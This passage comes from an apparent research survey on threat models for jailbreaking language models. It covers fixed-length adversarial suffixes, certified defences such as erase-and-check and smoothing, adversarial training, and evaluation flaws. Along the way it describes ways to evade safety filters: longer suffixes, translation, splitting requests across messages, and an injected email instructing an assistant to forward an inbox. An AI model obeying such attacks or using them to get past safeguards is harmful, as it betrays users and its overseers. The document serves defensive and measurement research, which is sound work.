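where x is the request, y is the opening of a compliant answer and p is the probability that the model gives to y. A larger m gives the search more freedom but takes more memory and time. The figure of 20 was therefore a setting of the search, like the number of optimisation steps. Later papers kept it, and Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, call it part of the "standard protocol". Carlini and Wagner's average loudness turned into an audio threshold in much the same way.

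### What 20 free tokens allow

For a request P and a limit of l tokens, Kumar and colleagues define the attacker's options as the set

{P + α : |α| ≤ l},

where α is the suffix and |α| is its length. The request stays fixed and the suffix can be anything. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ suffixes of exactly 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁰. By comparison, replacing any of the words in a 20-word sentence from lists of eight synonyms gives about 10¹⁹ texts.

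This limit restricts length, not distance. One could turn it into a distance by writing each token as a row of zeros with a single 1, as Fu and colleagues do to motivate their theory. Replacing a blank with any other token then changes the input by √2 in the L2 norm, so every 20-token suffix is √40, or about 6.3, from 20 blanks, whether it is a polite thank-you, gibberish or an instruction to ignore the request.

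The suffix can also be longer than the request. The 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, released by Zou and colleagues, range from 8 to 33 tokens and average 16, so an attacker with 20 tokens writes more than half of a typical prompt. This attacker cannot alter the request but can choose any tokens for the suffix, whereas an attacker on CIFAR-10 can alter every colour value by at most 3.1% of its range.

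The same limit also allows more possible suffixes when the model has a larger vocabulary. Compared with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 20 tokens can form about 8,300 times as many strings with a vocabulary of 50,257, the size Chen and colleagues used in some of their calculations. A suffix can also split into different tokens in the final test than it did during the search, for instance because of an extra space between the request and the suffix. When Chen and colleagues stopped checking that the tokens matched, their attack's success rate fell from 88.0% to 9.3%. An evaluator should therefore count tokens in the finished prompt, using the target model's tokenizer.

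The token limit also doesn't restrict how many suffixes the attacker tries, so a result "at 20 tokens" should be reported with the search effort. In the same tests, on 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-3-8B behind a filter for improbable text, the attack reached a success rate of 88.0% by trying 51,200 suffixes per request. Allowing up to five times as many steps raised the rate to 99.3%. These figures count any response that contains none of ten refusal phrases as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful.

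### Erasing tokens and checking the rest

No defender can test 10⁹⁰ suffixes, but a defender can undo them. Kumar and colleagues do this with a procedure called erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter, a model that labels a prompt harmful or safe. The defender chooses a maximum number of tokens to erase, d. For suffixes, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what is left.
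3. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
4. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version, and safe otherwise.

Suppose an attacker adds six tokens and d is 10. The sixth erasure leaves exactly the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the procedure must flag the attacked prompt, whatever the six tokens were. The last four erasures cut into the request and may leave something that looks harmless, but this does not change the result because the procedure needs only one flag.

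The same argument works for tokens in other positions, provided that one of the erasures removes exactly what the attacker added. The defender must try erasing every block of up to d tokens if the attacker inserts one unbroken block somewhere in the request, and every combination of up to d tokens if the attacker scatters single tokens through it. The table gives the number of erased versions for a received prompt of n = 50 tokens, with d = 20.

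| What the attacker adds | What the defender erases | Growth | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suffix | The last 1 to 20 tokens | d | 20 |
| One block anywhere | Every block of 1 to 20 tokens | nd | 810 (nd gives 1,000) |
| Scattered tokens | Every set of 1 to 20 tokens | at most nᵈ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The second count is below 1,000 because fewer long blocks than short ones fit in the prompt. There are 50 blocks of one token, 49 of two, and so on down to 31 of twenty, for a total of 810. The third count is the sum of C(50, k) for k from 1 to 20. It is far below the paper's bound of nᵈ, about 10³⁴, but a computer running a million checks per second would still need more than three and a half years for one prompt.

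Measured times show the same pattern. With a small, fast filter built on the language model DistilBERT, erasing blocks of up to 30 tokens took 0.30 seconds per prompt. Erasing scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, so the faster versions covered the attacks they knew of. Erasing even two separate blocks would take up to (nd)² checks, about a million in this example.

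### Why the certified figure is the same at any length

Using Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of the harmful AdvBench requests against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, and the procedure let through 97% of safe prompts. The 92% figure would be the same for suffixes of 5 or 500 tokens, and for adversarial tokens inserted within the prompt or scattered through it.

That sounds too good, but it follows from how the certificate works. Erase-and-check is guaranteed to run the filter on the original request, so its detection rate under attack is at least the filter's detection rate on unattacked requests:

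share of P + α flagged by erase-and-check ≥ share of P flagged by the filter, for |α| ≤ d.

The team therefore obtained the 92% without running an attack, by giving Llama 2 the plain AdvBench requests and counting how many it classified as harmful. The DistilBERT filter was trained on 400 of the requests and flagged all of the other 120, so its certified figure is 100%. With only 120 test requests, the true rate for similar requests could be as low as about 97.5%.

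The certificate is useful because the filters are easy to fool without it. When the team adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter directly, 12 added tokens reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero. But the certified percentage measures how well a filter recognises AdvBench's wording. The guarantee against suffixes covers only those of up to d tokens, so an attacker who knows that d is 20 can avoid it by adding 21.

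A larger d takes more time and raises the risk of false alarms, since each additional check could flag a harmless prompt. Kumar and colleagues reduced that risk by instructing Llama 2 to label short, incomplete requests "not harmful" and by training DistilBERT on fragments of safe prompts. Llama 2 still performed poorly on inserted blocks, and the team stopped at 12 tokens because accuracy and speed had deteriorated. DistilBERT classified 98.3% of safe prompts as safe even with blocks of up to 30 tokens.

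These safe prompts averaged 15 tokens and none exceeded 33, so erasing 20 tokens often leaves no text for the filter to misjudge. A 1,000-token prompt has 19,810 blocks of up to 20 tokens, and the published tests show little about how often erasing one of them would set off the filter.

Because one flag is enough, the procedure can also certify longer suffixes than a majority vote can. Kumar and colleagues compared it with a version that flags a prompt only if most of the erased versions look harmful, and proved that this version can certify a suffix of at most d/2 tokens, or 10 instead of 20 when d is 20. The one-flag rule suits a safety filter because few people want to disguise a harmless request as a harmful one. It wouldn't suit a classifier of film reviews, which has to resist attacks in both directions.

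The team also tested a faster version that checks a random 30% of the erasures. It detected more than 90% of attacked requests with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in under 0.03 seconds each. The sample includes the exact original prompt only about 30% of the time, so most detections must have come from prompts with part of the suffix still attached. A suffix often stops working when some of its tokens are removed. However, the attack targeted only the filter, and an attacker who knew about the erasures might find a suffix that still works after losing a few tokens.

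### Certificates from random substitutions

Randomised smoothing, which *AdaptDel* uses on text classifiers, also works for safety filters. Chen and colleagues make noisy copies of the prompt by replacing tokens instead of deleting words, so its length stays the same. Each token is replaced with probability β, either by a mask symbol or by a random token from the vocabulary. A second model then tries to restore readable text before the filter classifies it. The certified radius is measured in substituted tokens, which can be anywhere in the prompt.

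With masks, the proof follows the one for deleted words. If the filter flags a share p of the original prompt's noisy copies and the attacker substitutes r tokens, the filter must still flag at least p − (1 − βʳ) of the altered prompt's copies, where β is the chance that a token is masked. Suppose that β is 10% and p is 99.5%. After two substitutions, the filter must still flag at least 99.5% − 99% = 0.5% of the copies. With three, the masks hide every substituted token in only 0.1% of copies. The filter could miss all of these, because it misses 0.5% of the original's copies, so no detection is guaranteed and the radius is two.

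A guarantee that 0.5% of copies will be flagged is useful only if that is enough to block the prompt. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, or 46 copies in a million. They chose it by making 100,000 noisy copies of each of a set of harmless prompts. When the filter flagged none of a prompt's copies, the 99% upper limit on its false-alarm rate for that prompt was 0.0046%. The procedure is similar to erase-and-check, in which a single flag is enough to block a prompt.

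With GPT-4o as the filter and random tokens as the noise, the average certified radius on 50 AdvBench requests was 2.02 substitutions anywhere in the prompt. Each certificate used a million noisy copies and held with 99% confidence. When masks replaced random tokens as the noise, the average was 2.00.

These radii depend heavily on the threshold. Across six combinations of filter and noise, the average radius was about 1.6 at the chosen threshold, but it fell to between 0.8 and 0.9 when 1% of copies had to be flagged and to zero at 10%, so a majority vote would certify nothing. The spam filter in *AdaptDel* could certify about twelve word changes by vote because it could still recognise an email after deleting most of it. A 16-token request becomes unrecognisable when that much is removed. When Chen and colleagues raised the masking rate for a Llama-3-8B filter from 10% to 90%, the average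 radius fell from 1.82 to 0.12.

A much larger radius might not be desirable. For each request, the team estimated the smallest number of tokens that would have to be removed to eliminate the harmful meaning. That number minus one averaged 2.12, so changing about three well-chosen tokens would usually make the request harmless. The team made these annotations itself, without an independent check, but they suggest that the certificate for GPT-4o covers most of the substitutions that a filter ought to resist. One configuration exceeded the estimate, with an average radius of 2.76. It used Llama-3-8B as the filter and GPT-4o to restore the text, and GPT-4o could rebuild a harmful request from its context.

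### The padded suffix setting

Two substitutions are far fewer than the 20 tokens of a standard suffix. To get closer to suffix attacks, Chen and colleagues add 20 copies of a padding string to the end of the request and apply noise to everything after the first 10 tokens. With β at 25% and Llama-3-8B as the filter, the average radius in that region was 6.41 substitutions. Part of the improvement probably comes from the untouched opening, which often contains much of an AdvBench request.

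The figure of 6.41 applies to an attacker who may overwrite about six of the tokens after the first ten, including words of the request. It does not guarantee protection against an added six-token suffix, because adding tokens makes the prompt longer and the proof compares only prompts of equal length. Chen and colleagues state this restriction and decline to compare the figure with certificates from erasure.

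They also warn that a suffix certificate must hold at every length up to its limit. Their example is a defence that always deletes the last two tokens. This removes any two-token suffix, but if the suffix is only one token long, the defence also deletes the last token of the request, and the filter may then fail to flag what remains. A defence's certified radius should therefore be the smallest radius over all suffix lengths. Erase-and-check's certificate holds at every length up to d because the method tries erasing every number of tokens from zero to d.

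A more basic problem is that 20 tokens are enough to change the meaning of a prompt. Chen and colleagues give the example of a harmful request followed by an instruction to refuse it and explain why it is dangerous. The whole prompt is then arguably harmless, although it still contains the request word for word. Even the four words "Do not answer this" may be enough. Evaluators of image models assume that every picture within 8/255 of the original keeps its label, which is mostly true. The equivalent assumption is plainly false for some 20-token suffixes, and the token limit does not exclude them.

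Erase-and-check has to flag all such prompts if the filter flags the bare request. This does little harm when the user wanted a refusal, but it does more when a moderator pastes in a threatening message and adds, "Is this a threat? Answer yes or no." Erasing the question leaves only the message, and the procedure blocks a legitimate task. A higher limit blocks more of these prompts, so a longer certified suffix is not necessarily better. In the smoothing method, raising β to 100% gives an infinite radius, because the filter then ignores everything after the fixed opening.

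The same ambiguity affects attack results. Against defences that add random noise, 62% to 88% of responses were still refusals under the team's strongest 20-token attack. But adding a plain-English instruction not to answer made one of the noisy filters call a harmful request safe. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that their automated search misses many successful suffixes. They are probably right, but this suffix is weak evidence because the filter's answer may have been correct.

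### The assumption behind SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (2023) defends a language model by making several copies of a prompt and randomly changing a fixed share of the characters in each. It collects the model's response to each copy, checks whether each response is jailbroken, and returns one that agrees with the majority.

Its guarantee is the probability that the vote comes out safe, and it depends on an assumption about the attack. A suffix is "k-unstable" if it fails whenever k or more of its characters change. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, gives the proof, which treats the vote as a series of coin tosses. If a noisy copy has a probability a of changing at least k characters of the suffix, then for an odd number of copies N, the defence succeeds with a probability of at least

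Σ C(N, t) · aᵗ · (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over all t above N/2.

With 11 copies and a at 80%, this comes to 98.8%.

*SmoothLLM* calls the condition a simplifying assumption and supports it with tests on two models, Vicuna and Llama 2. But taken literally, it fails for any request that has two working suffixes of the same length that differ in at least k characters, because changing one into the other would not stop the attack. Random noise will almost never make that change, so the assumption is better understood as a statement about probability.

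*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) makes that change. It measured how success falls as noise increases for GCG and for PAIR, an attack that uses one language model to write prompts against another. Success declined exponentially instead of dropping to zero at some k. The paper proposes instead to call an attack "(k, ε)-unstable" if it fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k or more characters change.

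A small ε can lower the guarantee considerably after the vote. Suppose a is still 80% but 30% of attacks survive the changes. If the copies are independent, each is safe with a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, and the guarantee for 11 copies falls from 98.8% to about 66%. If half of the attacks survive, the minimum per copy is 40% and the guarantee drops to about 25%. When the minimum per copy is below 50%, adding more copies lowers the guarantee further.

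Either way, the guarantee covers only attacks that behave as assumed, whereas erase-and-check covers every suffix within a stated limit. An attacker can look for suffixes that tolerate noise. Chen and colleagues certified filters with the same kind of character noise without making this assumption, but the average certified radius ranged from 2.25 to 3.84 characters across filters, which is shorter than many single words.

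### Training on short suffixes to resist long ones

A developer can also train the model to refuse requests that carry adversarial suffixes. This adversarial training takes more computation as the suffixes get longer, because the developer has to search for new ones throughout training. Fu and colleagues concluded that resisting suffixes of length M requires training on suffixes whose length is proportional to √M.

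The proof concerns a much simpler system than a chatbot. The model is a single-layer linear transformer that reads a series of worked examples of a linear relationship and predicts the answer to one more. The "suffix" consists of additional examples that the attacker may shift by a limited L2 distance. Fu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the trained model's error under attack, and the term that depends on suffix length is proportional to

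M_test² / M_train⁴,

where M_train is the suffix length in training and M_test is the length in the attack. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps this term the same. So if training at 10 tokens were good enough against 30-token attacks, training at 20 should be about as good against 120-token attacks. The result gives no starting point for this calculation, because the constants for a real model are unknown.

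The team then trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting. This training took about 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

When the final attack was also GCG, success rates rose with the ratio √M_test / M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Results for other suffix attacks were mixed. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ. Two more attacks showed little correlation on most models, mainly because they almost never succeeded after training.

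A positive correlation is limited support for the square root in particular. Attacks tend to work better with longer suffixes and worse after training on longer ones, so a ratio of the plain lengths would probably correlate with success too. The experiments show that training on short suffixes helps against much longer attacks, but the evidence for the exact scaling law comes mostly from the simplified model. Adversarial training also gives no guarantee about a particular network, so a better search may still find a 20-token suffix that works.

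### Attacks outside every token limit

Erase-and-check, smoothing and SmoothLLM's guarantee all cover attacks that start from one fixed request and add or change a limited number of tokens or characters. Three common ways of getting around a refusal do not fit that description, and an attacker does not need to stay close to the original wording.

Paraphrasing replaces the request instead of adding to it. Erase-and-check still protects the paraphrase against suffixes, but only if the filter recognises the paraphrase as harmful on its own, which the 92% figure does not measure. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request for future work. Chen and colleagues exclude insertions, deletions and long prompts written by people.

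Fu and colleagues tested their models against PAIR, an attack that doesn't rely on suffixes. On Vicuna-7B, training with 20-token suffixes cut PAIR's success rate from 84% to 42%, while training with 50-token suffixes cut it only to 55%. The success rate of DeepInception, another non-suffix attack, fell from 76% to zero on the same model, so the benefit of this training depends on the attack.

Smoothing can even make a model refuse less often. Chen and colleagues tested an attack that puts examples of compliant answers before the request. Vicuna-7B refused 66% of the time without a defence, but only 16% with random token substitutions. The same defence raised refusals to at least 90% against every other attack in the comparison.

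An attacker can translate a request into another language. The translation may share no tokens with the English original, so a substitution budget would have to allow every token to change. Erasing tokens from the translation never recovers the original. A filter may still recognise the translated request, but that has to be measured separately for each language.

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which is harmless when read alone. A filter that checks one message at a time then has no harmful request to recover by erasing tokens. Checking the entire conversation gives the filter the whole request, but the certificate still requires the filter to recognise the conversation as harmful before the attacker adds anything to it.

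## Deciding whether a jailbreak has a distance to bound

Paraphrases and translations escape token limits because an attacker gains nothing by staying close to the original wording. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have no meaningful bound. A distance limit makes sense for images because the correct output depends on the input, but it has no comparable purpose for jailbreaks because the forbidden outputs are the same for every input.

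### Two definitions of a successful attack

In image classification, the attacker starts with an image x whose correct label is y(x), and looks for an image x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y(x).

The model f makes a mistake only if its answer is wrong for x′, the image it received. Nobody has labelled x′, so the evaluator uses the original image's label, y(x). The distance limit justifies this. Without the limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The model would correctly answer "dog", but the evaluator would record a successful attack because y(x) is "cat".

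For a jailbreak, the attacker looks for a prompt p such that

M(p) ∈ H,

where M(p) is the model's response and H is the set of responses it should never give. A response in H is a failure whatever the prompt was, so there is no label to carry over from an original. Adding a distance limit would not make the count of failures more accurate. It would only leave some real failures out.

Correct classification is therefore an input-dependent property, while never producing certain outputs is an input-independent one. Recent definitions of jailbreaks are mostly of the second kind. *AISA* (2026) counts any user prompt that elicits harmful, unsafe or policy-violating content as a jailbreak, however the attacker made it. Robey lets the attacker search over all strings of tokens. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) does start from an original harmful request, such as "How to rob a bank?", but doesn't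 limit how much the attacker may change it.

The original request still matters in these tests, because it states what the attacker wants. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, describe an attacker who turns a harmful request P into a different prompt and receives a response R. The attack succeeds if

Judge(R, P) = true,

which means that the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge never sees the rewritten prompt, because its wording may be too different from the original to reveal that intent.

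This test also shows that the forbidden outputs vary somewhat with the input. "Yes, that will work" is harmless in reply to a question about a cake but may be dangerous in reply to one about a poison. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, acknowledge that the prompt can affect whether a response is unsafe, and limit their study to strings that are harmful whatever the prompt.

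Rando and colleagues' premise is therefore too strong for some responses, but their conclusion still holds, because the danger of a "yes" depends on what the question means, and distance is a poor guide to meaning.

Whether a perturbation budget is needed depends on the task, so the answer can differ for the same model. When a language model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, each review has a correct answer, and a synonym budget makes as much sense as it does for any other classifier. A jailbreak test of the same model needs no such budget.

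### Who would notice the change

Some budgets are meant to keep people from noticing a change, rather than to keep the label the same. But the attacker who wrote a jailbreak prompt is usually the only person who sees it, and there is no reason to hide the change from them.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, made a similar argument about text filters shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Someone who wants to post hate speech has to get it past the filter and still convey the offensive meaning, but doesn't need to hide odd spelling from readers. In one example, a synonym attack on an obscene sentence changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and left the sentence close to nonsense. A cruder attack put a space inside the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end, which obviously altered the sentence but kept it obscene.

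They therefore give top priority to fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and keeping the attack cheap. Small edit distance and fluent, grammatical text come second. To test this ranking, they built an attack called ROCKET from simple rules, such as inserting a space, swapping two letters or adding distracting words. They compared it with published attacks on five kinds of security task. (Their collection of datasets is called Advbench, but it has no connection with the 520 harmful requests of the same name.)

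ROCKET succeeded against a hate-speech classifier 72.4% of the time, compared with 10.4% for TextFooler and 56.8% for BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words. But BERT-Attack had a higher success rate than ROCKET on three of the five tasks. ROCKET's clearer advantage was that it needed between 7 and 72 times fewer queries than BERT-Attack. Neither attack fooled the spam filter or the unreliable-news classifier more than 7.2% of the time. Giving up stealth greatly reduced the number of queries needed, but it did not reliably increase the success rate.

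The argument is stronger for jailbreaks than for hate speech, because a hateful post must at least make sense to its readers, while a jailbreak prompt can be gibberish to people as long as the model responds to it.

Whether stealth matters depends on who else sees the input. Gilmer and colleagues note that this person may be the attacker's collaborator, an adversary or a neutral third party. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, for example, are collaborators. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) gives examples where the reader is closer to an adversary. A phishing email has to pass a spam filter and then seem plausible to its recipient, and a fake review fails if readers can tell that a computer altered it. Chen, Gao and colleagues partly agree, saying that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent.

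These cases call for a limit on how suspicious a text seems, which doesn't have to be measured as a distance. The recipient of a phishing email, for example, has no original to compare it with. Tonni and colleagues asked people to rate how suspicious individual texts seemed, then trained a model to predict the ratings. An evaluator could set a limit on the predicted rating for texts that an attacker writes from scratch.

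### Constraints that survive

Jailbreaks and related attacks still have constraints. The table places them in the taxonomy of attacker action spaces that Gilmer and colleagues proposed.

| Situation | What the attack must achieve | Action space |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants some kind of harmful information from a chatbot | The answer supplies it | Content-constrained input |
| A benchmark assigns the harmful request | The answer fulfils that request | Content-preserving perturbation |
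| A user wants any forbidden output, perhaps for a screenshot | The output is forbidden | Unconstrained input |
| An attacker hides instructions for a model in a new web page | The page seems ordinary to visitors | Non-suspicious input |
| An attacker hides instructions in a document that its readers know well | Readers see no difference | Indistinguishable perturbation |
| A filter rejects odd text | The prompt passes the filter | Unconstrained input, with the filter as part of the target |

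**The request must keep its intent.** *DoubtProbe* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks, assumes the attacker may submit any text but must evade the defence and obtain an unsafe response. A real attacker chooses the request as well as the text, whereas in a benchmark the request is assigned. Gilmer and colleagues mention a similar difference between a spammer who wants to get any content past a filter and one who has a particular message to deliver.

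In both cases, the evaluator should look for the intent in the response, as Xu and colleagues do. A rule that every prompt must stay close to the original request would exclude attacks that split that request into several innocent questions, even though the attacker still gets the information.

**A prompt injection may have to escape a human reader's notice.** In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that a model will read for someone else. For example, an assistant that summarises a user's email might find a message with instructions to forward the whole inbox. The attacker may need to hide the instructions if people also read the material, but not if only the model reads it.

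Even when stealth matters, edit distance doesn't measure it. A paragraph of white text on a white page adds hundreds of characters that a reader can't see. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of an attack in which the change must be indistinguishable. Altering a well-known document comes close, but an attacker can usually choose a document that nobody will check.

Prompt injection is also an exception to the rule that forbidden outputs are the same for every input. Forwarding the user's inbox is correct if the user asked for it but wrong if a stranger asked for it in an email. The correct action depends on who gave the instruction, not on the length of the stranger's text, so an evaluator can say what the model should have done without limiting that text. Consistent with this, Rando and colleagues observe that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear and easy to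 measure, although the attacker's options remain unbounded.

**A filter may reject odd text.** Requiring attackers to write fluently for this reason assumes that the filter works. Kim and colleagues tested a defence that uses ChatGPT to paraphrase every prompt before the model reads it. It stopped nearly all GCG attacks, but they then broke it with an attack designed with the paraphrasing in mind. A test that includes the filter and lets the attacker submit anything would expose this kind of weakness, which a fluency rule could conceal.

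### Asking a model to repeat supplied text

Without a bound, some successful attacks give the attacker nothing new. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt made of "please repeat" followed by the harmful text. The response is in H, and the prompt satisfies *AISA*'s definition of a jailbreak, but the attacker already had everything the model produced.

One fix is to count a jailbreak as successful only if the response contains harmful content that the prompt did not supply. Success then depends on the input again, but the evaluator compares the prompt with the response, so distance from an original prompt still doesn't matter. The rule is hard to apply when an attacker supplies most of a dangerous procedure and asks the model to correct one step.

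It also does not suit every kind of harm. Repeating instructions the attacker supplied gives the attacker no new knowledge, but a company may not want its chatbot to repeat a slur even if the user typed it first. An evaluator therefore has to specify whether a rule concerns what the user learns or what the model says. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is no universal standard for which prompts count as valid or novel attacks.

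Refusing every request is also a trivial defence, because the model then never produces anything in H. A jailbreak result therefore needs a separate measure of how well the model answers harmless requests.

The requests in a benchmark can also be harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. In the original comparison, the unaltered prompts "succeeded" between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Limiting the attacker's changes could not have corrected this, because many of the prompts needed no changes to succeed.

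### What is lost without a bound

A distance limit defines a worst case. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write it as

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)) over all x̃ in C(x),

where C(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may use and d measures how much the output changes. An attack shows that the worst case is at least a certain size, and a certificate shows that it is at most a certain size. The two can come very close, as they did for Jia and colleagues' synonym lists.

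The equivalent for an unlimited jailbreak is 1 if any text produces a response in H, and 0 otherwise. A model that fails on one prompt in a billion therefore gets the same score as a model that fails on half of them. The condition M(p) ∈ H clearly describes failure, but its worst case is nearly useless for measuring improvement.

**Training has no fixed target.** Adversarial training covers only the inputs that the developer searches. Kim and colleagues studied what happens when the attacker can use inputs outside that set. To remove any doubt about the definition of harm, they used a simple rule that the response must not contain the word "purple", which they called the Purple Problem.

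They trained three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on questions that tend to elicit the word. With the better of two training methods, all three avoided it on every ordinary test question, but at most 3.5% of the time when the team added GCG suffixes. Further training with ten such suffixes raised the figure to 100% on suffixes the models had not seen. But the team had made those unseen suffixes for the models before the extra training. Suffixes optimised against the retrained models lowered the figure to between 0% and 8.7%.

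For one of the models, GCG found a working suffix of 20 tokens before any training. It needed at least 100 tokens after ordinary training and 300 after adversarial training. A test limited to 20 tokens would probably have made the trained model look secure, but a real attacker has no reason to stop at 20.

**Certificates cover only part of what an attacker can do.** Erase-and-check, for example, gives no guarantee against a reworded request. Rando and colleagues see little hope for principled defences while the goal and the attack space are so hard to define.

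Checking the output avoids part of this problem. A program that blocks every response containing "purple" enforces the rule for all prompts, of any length and in any language, because the rule is input-independent, meaning that whether a response breaks it depends only on the response. An image classifier's output can't be checked this way, because whether the label "cat" is right depends on the image. Kim and colleagues found that this kind of output filtering essentially solved existing jailbreak benchmarks, in some cases reducing toxic output by over 90%.

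The difficulty then becomes defining the forbidden output. A model that writes "p u r p l e" has obeyed the rule, but the reader still gets the word. With real harms, an attacker can aim for a response that is dangerous but falls outside the filter's definition. Rando and colleagues similarly argue that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so jailbreaks are not necessarily easier to prevent just because some outputs are never acceptable. The lack of a distance allows guarantees that cover every prompt, but only for rules that a program can check exactly.

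**Without a distance to bound, papers lack a common scale.** RobustBench can rank image classifiers because it evaluates every entry with the same perturbation budget and test of success. Robey says a similar platform for language models is harder to build, partly because researchers have no standard definition of a valid jailbreak.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how misleading comparisons can become. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG on the same model. For each request, the first attack sampled 392 responses under various settings and used a scoring model to choose the most promising one. GCG got a single response. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 attempts is

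1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

The two percentages therefore answer different questions, and the gap between them does not show which attack is better.

Errors in judging responses can also create false differences between models. Suppose that attacks truly succeed half the time on two models, and that an automated judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, the judge correctly counts 90% of real successes but also counts 30% of failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 60%. On the second, it counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures, so it reports 46%, and the second model seems much safer even though both are equally vulnerable.

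A distance limit would not fix either problem. Chouldechova and colleagues instead recommend a threat model that specifies the criteria for success, the distribution of harmful requests and the conditions under which the attacker works. A limit of 20 tokens could be one of those conditions, but the result would also depend on the number of attempts and the judge.

### The case for narrower problems

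Schwinn and colleagues argue that researchers should not try to measure every aspect of safety in every paper. A typical jailbreak study combines a varied set of harmful requests, an attack that optimises a substitute goal and a language model that judges the results. Each part introduces choices that can change the outcome. They propose several simpler objectives:

- A model must not use slurs, even when a user explicitly asks for them. A program can detect slurs much more reliably than it can detect harm in general.
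- An attack must raise the probability of a chosen reply. Researchers can follow this number throughout the search and don't need a judge.
- A model must withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The attacker's task is to find an input that releases the key.

With the hidden key, the researchers know in advance that a successful input exists, so an attack that fails to find one was too weak. Ordinary jailbreak tests lack this check. The usual check for images is to give the attacker an unlimited budget. Schwinn and colleagues say this does not carry over directly to chatbots, since even unlimited attacks often fail without a lot of human effort.

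These proposals simplify the goal and let the attacker use any wording, however far it is from an original prompt. The problem can also be bounded, and Rando and colleagues suggest fixed-length prefixes or limited changes to a sentence. They say that researchers have mostly avoided such problems to study realistic attackers. But they too favour formal, well-defined problems for work that aims at scientific understanding, so the two papers agree more than their titles suggest.

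A simple rule can still be a bad measure of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that one could define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which would be precise but meaningless. The Purple Problem has almost exactly this form. It is defensible because Kim and colleagues use it to test whether a defence can enforce a rule, and they don't present the word as harmful. The defences failed, which is a reason to doubt that the same methods can enforce harder rules. Passing the test would be only weak evidence that a model withholds dangerous information.

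Schwinn and colleagues also raise objections to their own proposal. Image defences that did well under norm limits have failed against simple colour changes and weather. People found that putting a harmful request in the past tense, or phrasing it politely, got past most leading models, and automated attacks had not revealed either weakness. Deployed systems also include filters and monitoring, which a test of an isolated model leaves out. These are good reasons to keep studying unrestricted attacks, but narrow tests can still help show whether one search method or training procedure works better than another.

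### What a bounded result can claim

Suppose a model refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test where GCG adds a 20-token suffix to each. The result supports a claim about that attack, with that suffix length, search effort, judge and set of requests. Even for similar requests under the same conditions, the attack's true success rate could be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. A certificate could extend the claim to every suffix of up to 20 tokens. Neither result justifies calling the model "robust to jailbreaks", because neither covers a paraphrase or a longer suffix.

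A chatbot user can type almost any text, so if a 20-token suffix obtains harmful instructions in a test, a real user could use it too, provided the deployed system has the same model and filters. The user wouldn't need access to the model's parameters, even if finding the suffix did require it.

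## Replacing distance with fluency, computation or number of queries

A jailbreak has no original that it must stay close to, so distance can't be used to limit the attacker. Researchers have instead limited how unlikely the prompt may look, how much computation the attacker may use to find it, and how many times the attacker may query the model. AI companies and government testers more often report how long an expert took to get past a model's safeguards.

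### How unlikely a prompt may look

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so a provider can block many of them by rejecting prompts with high perplexity, meaning text that is very improbable under a language model. Early perplexity filters computed the score with a neural network, sometimes the target model itself. The same prompt's score therefore varies between models, and an attacker may be able to fool the network. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) instead computes perplexity from a table of word-pair counts. The table gives the same score whichever model is under attack, takes almost no computation to use and shows exactly which word pair raised a prompt's perplexity.

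They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens, called bigrams, in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and computer code. With their smoothing rule written out, the probability that token b follows token a is

P(b | a) = (C(a, b) + 1) / (C(a) + V),

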